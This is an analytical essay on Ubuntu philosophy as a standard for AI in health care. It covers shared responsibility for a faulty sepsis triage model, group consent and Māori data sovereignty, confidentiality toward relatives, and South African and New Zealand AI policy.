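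Nobody had both full control and full knowledge. The nurse could have overruled the model but didn't know how it treated missing tests. The vendor could have changed the model but didn't know about the laboratory. The health ministry, which bought the model, knew about the laboratory but not how the model worked.

This doesn't excuse all of them, because people can be at fault for not knowing something they should have found out. The table compares what each would owe under individual fault and under shared responsibility. Ferlito and colleagues don't assign specific tasks, so the last column shows one way to apply their proposal.

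| | Individual fault | Shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Answers for the death if a competent nurse would have recognised sepsis without the model | Reports the error and tells the family honestly what happened, even if she did nothing wrong |
| Hospital | Pays if it trained staff badly, had too few on duty or pressed them to follow the model | Supports the family, rechecks other patients marked as routine, and includes nurses and relatives in the review |
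| Vendor | Pays if it should have asked what data the hospital would have | Explains how the model treats missing tests, corrects it and warns other customers |
| Ministry | Pays if it should have required a local test before buying | Requires local tests everywhere, and helps the family even if nobody was at fault |

The two approaches differ most if everyone took reasonable care. Under individual fault, the family would get nothing and nobody would have to change the model, whereas all four would still have work to do under shared responsibility.

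But if the vendor had known about the problem and hidden it, a meeting at which everyone agreed to learn lessons would let the vendor off too lightly. Ferlito and colleagues' example of putting support before blame concerns a well-meaning health worker, so it doesn't justify being equally gentle with a company that lied. The family would also find it hard to reconcile with people who won't admit what they did. So shared responsibility works better when it adds to individual fault than when it replaces it.

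### If everyone is responsible

An obvious objection to shared responsibility is that no one ends up taking it. In the sepsis case, the vendor might wait for the hospital's report while the hospital waits for instructions from the ministry, and the model would go on marking patients as routine. Ferlito and colleagues also note that philosophers disagree about whether a group can be a moral agent, and that a duty falling on everyone who sustains a practice could be very burdensome. They are unsure whether Ubuntu can avoid the second problem. If civilians share responsibility for a hospital's software, it is hard to say what each of them must do about it.

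The best reply is that people and institutions should be accountable for what they have the authority to change, and only for that. Mussie's relational impact assessment checks whether authority and accountability match in this way. Only the vendor can correct the model, so it should do so by a fixed date. Only the ministry can suspend the model in every public hospital, so it should answer for any delay. The nurse can overrule the model, but she has little real authority to do so if forty people are waiting and her manager counts how often she disagrees with it. Mussie would call this relational displacement. The hospital should either give her the time and freedom to disagree or accept more of the accountability itself.

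This reply works, but giving every duty an owner and a deadline divides responsibility more than it shares it. A hospital safety officer could assign duties this way without Ubuntu. Sharing still matters when someone fails to do their part. If the vendor goes bankrupt, for example, the ministry can't leave the model running because correcting it was the vendor's job. The remaining parties still have to switch it off and help the family.

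### What South Africa's guidelines require

The Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA), which regulates doctors and many other health practitioners, published revised guidelines on AI in late 2025, as Booklet 20 of its ethical guidance. HPCSA's *Updated Ethical Guidelines* (2025) describes them as being for all practitioners who use AI tools. According to Bowmans' *South Africa* (2025), a law firm's summary, the practitioner must always make the final decision and stays accountable for it. Practitioners may use only AI that someone has validated for reliability and cultural appropriateness, and patients who decline AI must not get worse care as a result. (Nurses have their own council, so in the sepsis case the booklet would bind the doctor on duty but not the triage nurse.)

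A doctor's indemnity might not cover everything she has to answer for. Hitzeroth (2026), in *AI scribing in healthcare*, explains that Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, helps members with negligence claims about their own judgement but would not normally cover a failure of the software itself. In a state hospital, claims may fall to the hospital or the health department instead. Hitzeroth (2026), in *AI*, also passes on advice that doctors resist the temptation to defer to the software in the hope of avoiding blame.

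A task team of the South African Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, commented on a draft of the booklet in early 2025 and says that the council did not consider its suggestions. In 2026 team members Mahomed, Ncube, Dhai and two others published a critique, *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. One of their main complaints is, in effect, that practitioners may be liable for faults in software they can't inspect, because the council regulates only practitioners registered in South Africa and many AI vendors are based abroad. Mahomed and colleagues want the booklet to require vendors to accept dispute resolution in South Africa. The council has no authority over vendors, but it could tell practitioners not to use tools from those that refuse.

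Mahomed and colleagues also want the council to define meaningful human oversight. South African data protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor who approves the software's output without examining it may not provide enough human involvement to satisfy it. The researchers propose three risk levels. Software that informs triage is high-risk and would need local validation, logs, regular audits and a way to report incidents. Local validation would probably have revealed how the sepsis model treated missing tests. But the moderate level covers decision-support tools that a clinician reviews. The sepsis model could fit that description too, so a vendor could argue for the lighter rules.

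Neither the guidelines nor the critique seems to depend much on Ubuntu. Bowmans' summary of the booklet doesn't mention it, and lists respect for patient autonomy, privacy and confidentiality under ethics. Mahomed and colleagues do appeal to Ubuntu and insist that they mean it as a practical directive. They want changes to procedures, with communities helping to create AI tools, clear channels for reporting harm, and approval criteria that cover language, rural access and suitability for public hospitals. But they also cite WHO, the European Union's AI Act and South Africa's own AI policy framework in support of fairness and local testing, and their case for better oversight and vendor accountability rests mostly on law and on fairness to practitioners. Their recommendations don't include helping a family when nobody is at fault, although this is where Ferlito and colleagues' approach differs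 most from one based on individual fault.

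## Consent, privacy and ownership when health data concern a group

The general consent form that Penda's patients signed follows the standard model in medical ethics, in which each person decides what others may do with their data. According to *Data Ethics in the Era of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Mahamadou, Ochasi and Altman, 2024), under this model a researcher must give people the information a reasonable person would use to decide, in words they can understand, and nobody may coerce them. A company needs a person's explicit consent to train AI on data that identify them, unless there is an ethically acceptable reason to waive it.

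### What one person's consent can't cover

Individual consent works well when data concern only the person who gives it, but health data often concern other people. If a woman inherited a harmful variant of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, each of her siblings has about a 50% chance of carrying it. When she gives her genome data to a company, she also reveals information about relatives who have not consented.

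Data can also reveal facts about a whole population. Suppose a company wants to use a village clinic's records to train a model that predicts kidney disease. Of the 1,000 villagers, 900 agree and 100 refuse. The company finds early kidney disease in 20% of those who agreed, compared with 8% nationally. An insurer that sees this result could charge everyone in the village more, including the 100 who refused, because their risk is probably about 20% too.

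Neither removing names nor using more sophisticated methods solves this problem. Mahamadou and colleagues mention differential privacy, in which researchers add random noise so that including or excluding any one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the researchers choose. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so a villager risks very little by taking part. But the results still show the village's 20% rate, because researchers use the method to learn such patterns. Federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own computers and never shares the records, has the same limit.

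The Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, experienced this kind of harm. In the 1990s some of them gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be a diabetes study, although the consent form was broader. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the people's ancient migration. The migration research conflicted with the Havasupai belief that they originated in the canyon. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the dispute and returned the blood. Better consent forms would have helped the donors, but the findings about inbreeding and origins concerned every Havasupai, including those who gave no blood.

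### What the Ubuntu proposals require

Mahamadou and colleagues use the term "data colonialism" to describe how Western technology companies extract and control people's data through networks the companies built and own, with or without explicit consent. On this view, consent isn't enough to make a project fair. Villagers could all agree to share their health records and still end up paying a foreign company for a model trained on them. People who fear this may withhold their data, and then models will work less well for them.

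Their proposal on consent is less clear. They write that approval from community leaders, village heads or elders "may be sufficient for research" in some African settings, but later they require every individual's explicit consent before a company trains AI on identifiable data, and describe the leaders' approval as an extra protection. The second rule is much easier to defend, because the first would let a village head hand over the records of people who had objected.

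They hesitate about privacy in the same way. They write that everyone has a right to control the release of her health information, but that many Africans also think relatives have a stake in a person's health and should know about her illness. They don't explain which consideration a hospital should follow when the two conflict.

Mahamadou and colleagues are more definite about money. They argue that institutions should treat AI data generated with public funds as a public good and use the profits to provide health benefits for all. They also argue that the patients whose data the institutions used should benefit. The kidney company might therefore owe the village tests and treatment, though the paper doesn't specify how much.

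In *The Ubuntu Way*, Odero, Nderitu and colleagues (2024) give clearer instructions for AI health research. They want to prevent "ethics dumping", in which researchers from richer countries do in Africa what the rules at home would forbid. Their framework has four principles, including communalism and openness, under which the kidney researchers would explain the model to the village and consider its effects on everyone there, not only on the people whose records they used. Harmony and support would require them to check the model for unfair bias and answer to some form of community oversight. Community-oriented decision-making would require each villager's agreement, the community's approval and the endorsement of local gatekeepers, and it might give villagers a part in designing the tool.

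The remaining principle, research prioritisation and community empowerment, is the most demanding. It requires researchers to limit environmental harm from the equipment and to begin only if the infrastructure exists to distribute the resulting technology fairly. If nobody near the village can treat kidney disease, the project shouldn't start, even if all 1,000 villagers consent. The standard model would let it go ahead. But a strict version of the rule would also stop early research in the poorest places, which have the least infrastructure and may need the research most. A funded promise to build the missing services seems a better condition.

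Odero and colleagues don't reject existing research ethics, and some of their framework isn't distinctively Ubuntu. For example, they connect communalism with seeking the greatest good for the greatest number, which is close to the utilitarian standard that Metz rejects.

### The CARE principles and Māori data sovereignty

Indigenous organisations have turned similar concerns into rules about who controls data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and activists, published the CARE principles in 2019. It wanted to balance the movement for open data, which makes data easier to share but pays little attention to power and history. If the village in the kidney example belonged to an Indigenous people, the principles would apply roughly as follows:

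- Collective benefit: the people as a whole must gain from the project, for example through better kidney care.
- Authority to control: the people's own institutions decide who may use the data and for what.
- Responsibility: the company must show how its work supports the people's self-determination, and help them develop the skills to manage data themselves.
- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody has planned yet.

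The second principle conflicts with part of the proposal from Mahamadou and colleagues. They suggest putting large amounts of health data in a repository open to researchers as a global public good. Under CARE, a people could refuse to put its data there, however useful researchers would find it.

Māori data sovereignty applies the same idea in New Zealand. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports the technologist Amber Craig's view that information is a living *taonga*, or treasure, which people look after but don't own. Unlike an owner, who can sell data outright, a guardian must consider everyone connected to the data, including later generations. The principles of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, require free, prior and informed consent and storage in New Zealand whenever possible. They also require balancing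 individual and group rights, and allow the group's rights to prevail in some contexts.

### How New Zealand's health service reviews AI

Anyone who plans to develop or use AI in New Zealand's public health service must register the plan with a national expert group. According to Health New Zealand's *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group*, the group assesses Māori health and Māori data sovereignty alongside clinical usefulness, bias, privacy and contracts. It then sends its endorsement or concerns to the bodies that make the final decision. On Health New Zealand's *AI Proposal* form, applicants must explain how the problem affects Māori, whether Māori are on the team or have had a say, and how they will test the tool specifically with Māori.

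This gives Māori a part in the review but not control over the result. Two of the group's 19 listed members work in the agency's Māori health service, and others may be Māori. The group aims for "consensus", which it defines as agreement by at least half the members present, and the chair decides a tied vote. The terms of reference mention no Māori veto, and Health New Zealand can remove any member at any time. CARE's authority to control seems to require at least the power to refuse. The law doesn't give Māori that power either. In the University of Auckland's *AI in Health* (2026), the group's chair, Robyn Whittaker, pointed out that New Zealand has no specific legislation on AI in health care.

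One of the group's public decisions concerns Heidi, an AI scribe that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. *Two AI medical scribes endorsed by Health NZ* (McBeth, 2025) reported that Heidi and another scribe, iMedX, had passed reviews by the expert group and by privacy and security staff. Heidi's maker says that in a pilot in Hawke's Bay, average documentation time fell from about 17 minutes per patient to just over four. Health New Zealand then planned 1,000 licences for clinicians in emergency departments and another 100 for mental health crisis teams there.

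Health New Zealand's *Generative AI and Large Language Models* endorses the Enterprise version of Heidi, an AI scribe, but not the free one. It also warns that public models are unlikely to respect Māori data sovereignty, because their providers typically keep what users enter. Health New Zealand had the same worry about free scribes when it built its own, Tuhi. Its briefing *Use of AI driven Clinical Documentation* explains that the agency built Tuhi because overseas companies seemed likely to use New Zealanders' data to develop their products and might never adapt their software to local accents and the Māori words people use in everyday conversation.

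eHealthNews.nz reported that Heidi's review covered data sovereignty, but Heidi's model runs in Australia. According to one assessment, the vendor had not made clear where the model was and had until February 2026 to resolve this. In a May letter released under New Zealand's freedom of information law, Health New Zealand (2026) confirmed that the model was in Sydney and said Heidi had promised to move it to New Zealand when infrastructure became available. Under Te Mana Raraunga's principles, data should be stored locally where possible, so hosting the model in Sydney might be acceptable for now. Location also matters less than control, since a company in Auckland could misuse Māori data too.

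The public endorsement contains no separate finding on Māori data. The review has changed what applicants must explain and test, but the Heidi decision doesn't show that Māori data sovereignty changed a verdict.

### Breaking a confidence to improve relationships

Clinicians face a smaller version of the same problem when one patient's information matters to her family. In a 2019 review of writing on Ubuntu, Cornelius Ewuoso and Susan Hall proposed that in such conflicts a clinician may breach a principle, such as confidentiality, if doing so is more likely than not to enhance communal relationships.

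The woman with the BRCA1 variant refuses to tell her sister, who could have a genetic test and, if she carries the variant, regular scans or preventive surgery. If the doctor thinks that telling the sister has a 40% chance of bringing the family closer and a 60% chance of causing a lasting quarrel, the rule seems to require silence, even though the sister might die of a cancer she could have prevented.

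A defender could reply that enhancing relationships means more than getting on well. In Metz's account, solidarity includes acting for other people's good, so a warning that might save the sister's life expresses solidarity even if it starts a quarrel. This is a better answer, but it requires the doctor to judge what the relatives owe one another rather than predict whether the family will be closer, and the words "more likely than not" don't help her make that judgment.

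Western law can also take a relative's interests into account. A man in England with Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, refused to let doctors tell his pregnant daughter about it. She had a 50% chance of inheriting the disease, and later learned that she had. She sued, and in 2020 the High Court held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality. She lost, partly because the court thought their decision not to tell her was reasonable. Ubuntu gives a different reason for warning a relative, but a clinician can also decide to do so without it.

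The approaches differ more over HIV. *Moral challenges and understanding of clinical ethics in Tanzanian hospitals* describes health workers who thought they could disclose confidential information to relatives involved in a patient's care, for instance because the relatives were paying for it. The paper argues that ubuntu would justify this in some circumstances. The Medical Council of Tanganyika allows disclosure only with the patient's consent, to comply with the law, or in the interest of the public or community. A relative's paying for care doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions.

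Suppose a woman with HIV doesn't want her husband's parents, who pay for her care, to know she has it. Her doctor thinks there is a 60% chance they would support her and a 40% chance they would throw her out. Ewuoso and Hall's rule allows disclosure because support is more likely, but it doesn't account for how much worse the bad outcome would be. If support is worth 1 and losing her home is worth −10, the expected value of disclosure is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.4.

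Counting the size of each effect would fix this example, but it would still let a clinician disclose the woman's secret against her will whenever the family would gain enough. Metz rules out this sort of reasoning when he forbids very unfriendly means of producing more friendship. The woman also knows her in-laws better than the doctor does, so her refusal is evidence that telling them is dangerous. And if people learn that the clinic tells families, some won't come for a test.

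Her husband has a stronger claim than his parents because he could catch the virus. But treatment prevents sexual transmission once it has suppressed the virus, so the doctor would need to know whether hers is working. A better rule than Ewuoso and Hall's would allow disclosure only to prevent serious harm to a particular person, and only after the patient has had help and time to tell that person herself. Relatives who pay for the care can know what it costs without knowing the diagnosis.

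### When the individual and the group disagree

The community may approve the kidney project although one woman refuses to take part, or reject it although one man wants to. The table shows what each approach would do with the dissenting person's record.

| Approach | Community agrees, woman refuses | Man agrees, community refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Leave her record out | Use his record |
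| Mahamadou and colleagues, if leaders' approval is sufficient | Use her record | Unclear, since sufficient approval need not be necessary |
| Mahamadou and colleagues, if it is an extra protection | Leave her record out | Leave his record out |
| Odero and colleagues | Leave her record out | Leave his record out |
| CARE principles | Depends on the people's own rules | Leave his record out if it forms part of the people's data |
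| Ewuoso and Hall's rule | Depends on the likely effect on relationships | Depends on the likely effect on relationships |

The woman's case is the easier one. The company can leave out one record in 1,000 and lose almost nothing, so the project's benefit to the village is a poor reason to override her. Leaving her out won't protect her from the insurer, though, because the model will still describe people like her. That protection requires a limit on how anyone may use the results, such as a ban on using them to set premiums. The community is better placed than she is to demand that limit before the project starts.

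Her refusal would matter more if the project needed nearly everyone to take part. In 2021, Māori health organisations asked New Zealand's Ministry of Health for the details of unvaccinated Māori, to contact them about Covid-19 vaccines. The ministry refused to release much of the data, and the High Court told it to reconsider. The organisations soon went back to court, complaining that the ministry had offered only to discuss 15 Auckland suburbs with a total of 180 unvaccinated Māori. The people whose details were requested had not consented to the disclosure, but most had probably not refused it either, and the threat to their communities was urgent. A long-term project to train a commercial model would have a much weaker case for going ahead without asking.

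If the man wants a hospital's AI to use his record for his own treatment, the community has little reason to stop him. If he gives it to the kidney company, his record alone reveals almost nothing about his neighbours, but if 300 people do the same, the company can estimate the village's rate anyway. The community can therefore reasonably refuse to let the company study the village as a group. It has a weaker claim to keep him out of a national study that doesn't identify where he lives.

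Requiring consent from both the village and the individual leaves researchers with fewer records. If 80% of villages approve a project and 90% of people in each approving village agree, researchers get 72% of the records rather than 90%. The missing villages may differ from the others, so a model trained without their records may work less well for the people who live there. This is a reason to offer villages better terms rather than to ignore their refusal.

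All these rules assume that somebody can speak for the group. Mahamadou and colleagues name leaders, village heads and elders, but concede that gatekeepers' interests can compete with those of individuals. Odero and colleagues admit that Ubuntu doesn't settle whether "the community" is local, national or international. If the kidney company may choose, it can go to whichever body is most likely to agree. (Leaders can also silence people within the community, which is a problem for Ubuntu more generally.)

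Several groups could represent Māori in New Zealand. *Iwi*, or tribes, have their own leaders, and RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reported that a body working for these leaders had drawn up an AI framework and was urging government agencies to adopt it. Iwi leaders answer to their iwi, while the members of the health service's expert group answer to the agency that appoints them. The government can also abolish official Māori bodies. RNZ's *Te Whatu Ora's Māori data sovereignty tool not yet ready* (2024) reported that the Māori Health Agency had developed a tool to protect Māori health data, with the approval of boards that represent iwi and Māori locally. The government was about to abolish the agency, and the health service wasn't ready to use the tool.

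## Is Ubuntu definite and shared enough to judge by?

Odero and colleagues admit that Ubuntu doesn't settle who "the community" is. Yilma goes further, arguing that Ubuntu has no clear set of principles, that nobody has worked out how to apply it to AI, and that it isn't shared across Africa or even firmly established in Southern Africa.

Some of these objections are to Ubuntu as a description of what Africans believe and how they live, and others are to Ubuntu as a moral theory of what people owe each other. The description could be false even if the theory is right. Few people in eighteenth-century Prussia lived by Kant's ethics, but philosophers don't count that against his theory.

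The description matters more when someone uses it as a reason. If a hospital in Accra tells a patient it will discuss her results with her brothers because this is the African way, she can reply that it isn't her way, and the hospital has no good answer.

### Whether Ubuntu is too vague

Yilma begins with the lists of values that scholars use to explain Ubuntu. Gwagwa and colleagues, for example, name solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, but each of these words needs explaining too. Nor can a developer work out what to build from the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Yilma accepts that engineers can design software around moral values, but only if they know what the values require.

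A team building an app for booking clinic appointments could defend either of two opposite designs as promoting harmony. The app could show relatives each other's appointments so that they can travel together, or hide them so that a daughter's visit to the family planning clinic doesn't start a quarrel.

The word has also meant different things to different people. Yilma cites research that found writers using it for an ideology, a worldview and a philosophy, and applying it to government, reconciliation and business. According to the same research, the "person through other persons" formula became popular only in the early 1990s. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* (2024) quotes the scholar Nyasha Mboti, who called definitions of Ubuntu "consistently and purposefully fuzzy".

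The University of Cape Town article finds the same weakness in much of the writing on AI. A typical paper describes a problem such as bias or data colonialism, introduces Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism, and praises care, solidarity and shared responsibility. It doesn't explain what anyone should decide differently. Ubuntu gives such a paper "a warmer cultural tone", but the analysis would be the same without it.

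This is a fair criticism of many papers, but most moral ideas are vague until people work on them. A surgeon can't tell from the phrase "respect autonomy" what to say before an operation. She knows because courts, ethics committees and researchers spent decades working out what patients must hear and who can decide for them when they are unconscious. Ubuntu has had much less of this work, and Yilma ends by calling for more. His argument therefore shows that Ubuntu is unfinished, not that it can't be made definite.

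Metz's principle is more definite than the saying. Solidarity requires acting for the daughter's good, and revealing her visit to make the family look united would probably harm her. The app should therefore keep appointments private and let each person share their own. But someone defending privacy would design it the same way, so Ubuntu gives a clear answer here without changing the design.

Ubuntu does change some other cases. According to the University of Cape Town article, the most substantial work is on consent and privacy. Some scholars propose a data commons, in which people govern data together as a shared resource instead of selling it.

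The article's other main example is the environment. Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) use Ubuntu to argue that damage to nature is more than a loss of resources, because nature is part of a chain of relationships that includes ancestors, deities and future generations, and damaging it breaks those relationships.

Suppose a data centre would dry up a village's spring, and the centre's owner offers to drill a borehole that supplies twice as much water. An assessor who counts only water and health would probably approve. If the villagers honour their ancestors at the spring, an assessor who follows Mensah and van Wynsberghe would say that the borehole replaces the water but not the spring as a place to honour them. A utilitarian could count the villagers' distress, but only for as long as it lasted. The University of Cape Town article points out that Mensah and van Wynsberghe say little about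 procedure. An assessor would still need to know who can refuse the borehole and whether any offer would be enough.

### What two assessors could agree on

A criterion is definite enough if two trained assessors who look at the same system separately usually reach the same answer. Some of the criteria that follow from Ubuntu would probably pass this test, and others would not. The last column of the table is a guess, since nobody seems to have published a test of agreement on any of these criteria.

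| Criterion | What assessors would check | Likely agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Consent from both group and individual | Whether a body named in advance approved the project, and whether each person whose record it uses agreed | High |
| Help after harm | Whether the hospital has promised, and set aside money, to support a harmed patient's family even if nobody is at fault | High |
| Carers' understanding | Whether the person who will look after the patient can explain the treatment plan | High, if assessors have a list of correct answers |
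| Say in decisions | Whether patients and carers, interviewed separately, had as much part as they wanted | Moderate, because patients and carers may give conflicting accounts |
| Trust | Whether patients trust their clinicians more or less since the system arrived | Moderate, because assessors may disagree about how large a change matters |
| Harmony | Whether the system makes the community more harmonious | Low |

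Testing whether assessors agree on a criterion from Ubuntu would be inexpensive. Suppose two assessors each visit the same 100 clinics, each passes 70 of them, and they give the same verdict on 80. They would agree on about 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The physicians who looked for clinical errors in Penda's notes had a kappa of only about half that, so a criterion from Ubuntu could be far from perfect and still be more reliable than some of the measures that evaluators already use.

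The assessors also agreed closely on two of the most distinctive criteria, group consent and help after harm. But a definite criterion is easier to satisfy on paper. For example, a company could get a signature from a compliant chief, and both assessors would correctly record that the named body had approved.

### Whether it is African, and still lived

Yilma notes that even strong supporters of Ubuntu in AI ethics, including Gwagwa and Mhlambi, describe it as a Southern African idea. Metz's definition of African ethics leaves out the Arab north, and he thinks a theory can be more or less African. Ubuntu therefore can't be the shared ethic of the African Union, whose members include Egypt and Tunisia.

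*Centering Africa* makes a related complaint about bioethics, where many writers treat Ubuntu as a belief all Africans share and as the only theory Africa has produced. It recommends the work of anthropologist Francis Nyamnjoh, who argues that every person and every body of knowledge is incomplete and develops through encounters with others. He rejects the division of ideas into African and Western. Someone who agreed with him would worry less about whether an AI standard is authentically African than about whether its writers had learned anything from the people it affects.

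People may no longer live by Ubuntu, even in Southern Africa. In "The end of Ubuntu" (2013), the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that it suited small, traditional communities and that "industrialisation and modernity" have replaced the setting in which it made sense. They also accused political elites of promoting it for their own purposes, and concluded that scholars and politicians should stop appealing to it.

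Yilma largely agrees. He adds that South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned Ubuntu but the current one doesn't, that one researcher found no conscious attempt by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission to use it, and that South Africans have repeatedly attacked migrants from other African countries.

Metz replied in "Just the beginning for ubuntu" (2014) that these arguments give no good reason to abandon Ubuntu, and that serious work on what it means for a modern society had barely started. He is right about Ubuntu as a moral theory. Politicians also abuse talk of freedom, and that doesn't discredit freedom as an ideal. Similarly, a mob that burns down a Somali shopkeeper's store violates Ubuntu, but this doesn't show that Ubuntu is wrong. The attacks are better evidence against the claim that people accept Ubuntu, though not decisive, because people often break rules they sincerely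 accept.

Modern life raises one difficulty for the theory, because nobody is obliged to do what they can't, and a busy clinician in Nairobi can't get to know every family. But she can ask who will look after the patient at home, and Metz's principle covers strangers, so it doesn't require everyone to know each other.

The evidence from South African law is also more mixed than Yilma suggests. When the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges appealed to ubuntu. In a 2006 defamation case, two judges used it to argue that the law should rely more on apologies and less on damages. Judges have therefore kept using the idea even though the constitution does not mention it. Still, the rights to life and dignity were enough to end the death penalty, so ubuntu may not have changed that verdict. The proposal about apologies is a clearer example of ubuntu supporting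 a different remedy.

Court judgments don't show how ordinary people live. Rennie Naidoo, in Wits University's *Can Ubuntu survive the age of AI?* (2026), describes Ubuntu as a moral tradition that South Africans live with, but warns that social trust in the country is fragile. This is one scholar's impression. Observing what people do would give better evidence, for example whether neighbours still share the care of a sick person in a city where most of them arrived as strangers.

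### Ubuntu in African AI policy

If Ubuntu were widely accepted, African governments might be expected to use it in their AI policies. Yilma read five national strategies and several continental documents, and found very little of it. (Smart Africa is an alliance of African governments, and the OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.)

| Document | What it offers on AI ethics | Ubuntu |
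|---|---|---|
| Mauritius, 2018 | Calls for a code of ethics without supplying one | Absent |
| Egypt, 2019, with a charter in 2023 | Five common principles, interpreting UNESCO, OECD and EU guidelines | Absent |
| Smart Africa's blueprint, 2021 | Tells governments to include an ethical framework | Absent |
| Ghana, 2022 | Plans to review and circulate OECD and UNESCO guidelines | Absent |
| Benin, 2023 | Lists values for future laws, including peace and solidarity | Indirect |
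| Rwanda, 2023 | Promises practical guidelines | Absent |
| African Union strategy, 2024 | Wants future guidelines to respect African values | Named as an example |

Yilma counts Benin's strategy as the exception, but this is doubtful. Yilma's reason is that the strategy mentions people, the planet, peace and solidarity, which scholars often connect with Ubuntu. However, "people, planet, prosperity, peace" are four of the five headings of the UN's 2030 development agenda, and Benin lists all four in that order. The other values Yilma quotes, including solidarity, closely match the principles in Jobin and colleagues' survey of mostly Western guidelines. The drafters may well have combined those two lists without thinking of Ubuntu.

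But these strategies are weak evidence about Southern Africa. Yilma chose the five countries because they had published strategies in English, and none is on the Southern African mainland, where Ubuntu is supposed to be strongest. His review is evidence against a pan-African Ubuntu but barely tests the Southern African one. The most relevant document is Smart Africa's blueprint, because South Africa led the work on it. Governments may also leave Ubuntu out for reasons unrelated to what people believe. Yilma suspects that drafting teams drawn mostly from digital ministries included too few people who knew about ethics.

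The African Union's strategy does name Ubuntu, although Yilma's conclusion overlooks this. The strategy says that future guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". This is a poor definition, since neither Metz nor Gyekye puts the community above the individual. Yilma adds that "respect" could mean building guidelines on Ubuntu or merely avoiding damage to it.

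The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, had gone further in Resolution 473 (2021). It asked governments to seriously consider African "values, norms and ethics" when they regulate AI, and listed these as Ubuntu, a communitarian ethos, freedom from domination of one people by another, and freedom from racial and other discrimination. A footnote defines Ubuntu as the shared humanity that connects people, which wouldn't help an assessor much. The resolution doesn't bind governments. The Commission also promised a study that would lead to guidelines, but the draft published in April 2025 has only a few pages on ethics and leaves governments and others to identify the values themselves.

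### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa's own AI policy would be a better test, but the country doesn't have one yet. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) came out for public comment on 10 April. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained sources that a generative AI tool had invented, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

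Malatsi then appointed a panel of AI researchers, lawyers and governance specialists to rebuild the policy, TechCentral reported. Van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026) reports that the new version should reach the cabinet by March 2027 and that the public can comment only after that. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), from late November, reports that officials said they had no mandate to discuss the redraft with MPs. The committee was also considering a proposal for a separate AI Act. So nobody outside the process knows whether the next version will mention Ubuntu.

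The withdrawn draft described Ubuntu prominently but made little use of it. It called Ubuntu "a beacon and a lens" that guides AI policy in respecting dignity, fairness and social equity. It concluded that AI should serve the common good and promote everyone's well-being. Deleting the word "Ubuntu" from this passage would not change any of its instructions. The draft's six "key principles of responsible AI" were the same as Microsoft's, in the same order: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

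Yet the draft also proposed a measure that fits Ubuntu well, an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine. In the sepsis case, the fund could have paid the dead woman's family even if nobody was at fault. Ferlito and colleagues' proposal didn't provide for such a payment. The drafters modelled the fund on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured in crashes, and didn't derive it from Ubuntu. An assessor who cares about results should prefer the fund to the beacon.

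### Power within the community

Ubuntu could be definite and widely shared but still be a bad standard if it let powerful people speak for everyone else. According to *Centering Africa*, female African theorists have warned that emphasizing the community helps preserve a conservative patriarchy and silences other voices.

Suppose a maternal health service uses AI to send test results and advice to each household's phone. In most homes the husband keeps the phone. The village holds a meeting, and all 100 adults raise their hands in favour. In a secret vote, 30 women would have said no, because they don't want their husbands to read their results. These women raised their hands because they rely on their neighbours for childcare and loans and don't want a reputation for causing trouble. An assessor who checks only for the community's approval will pass the service.

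Many of the African ethicists whom Metz discusses prefer consensus to majority voting, partly because it protects minorities. Under consensus, one woman could in principle block the service, whereas 51 votes would defeat her in a ballot, but she would have to object in front of everyone. A village could get much of the benefit of both methods by collecting objections privately and then discussing them without naming anyone.

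Metz can answer part of this criticism. His principle requires solidarity as well as a shared identity, so a husband who uses the test results to control his wife acts wrongly, even if the village is united. The women's silence is evidence that they lack the standing to help decide what "we" want, so on this reading patriarchy violates Ubuntu.

Metz's answer works less well when nobody is hostile. A husband might love his wife, read her test results, and make the medical decisions he thinks best for her. She grew up expecting this and is happy with it. They think of themselves as a "we", and he acts for her good. Metz could say that they aren't really pursuing shared goals if the husband always sets them, but she may sincerely share them. Many feminists would still object that she never had a fair chance to want anything else. This is a problem for the theory as well as for how people practise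 it, because identity and solidarity don't obviously rule out well-meant inequality.

Mensah and van Wynsberghe use African feminist ethics to revise Ubuntu. According to the University of Cape Town article, they keep its emphasis on care and interdependence but want it to pay attention to power between men and women. They argue that debates about sustainable AI ignore the African women who bear many of AI's harms. For example, mines that supply AI hardware and dumps for discarded electronics often harm or displace women who farm and care for families. They ask for accountability within these relationships and repair of the damage.

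This could reverse an assessment. Suppose a mine that supplies metals for AI chips would bring a village 80 jobs, nearly all for men, and destroy the plots where 60 women grow food. The village council approves, and average income will rise. The women have farmed the land for decades, but custom gives the title to their husbands' families, so any compensation goes to the men. A utilitarian might approve the mine if the gains were large enough, and someone who looked only at legal property rights would see that the owners had agreed. On the feminist version of Ubuntu, the women have a claim because their families depend on their work and the work depends on the land, so the company should not dig unless it first gives them other land.

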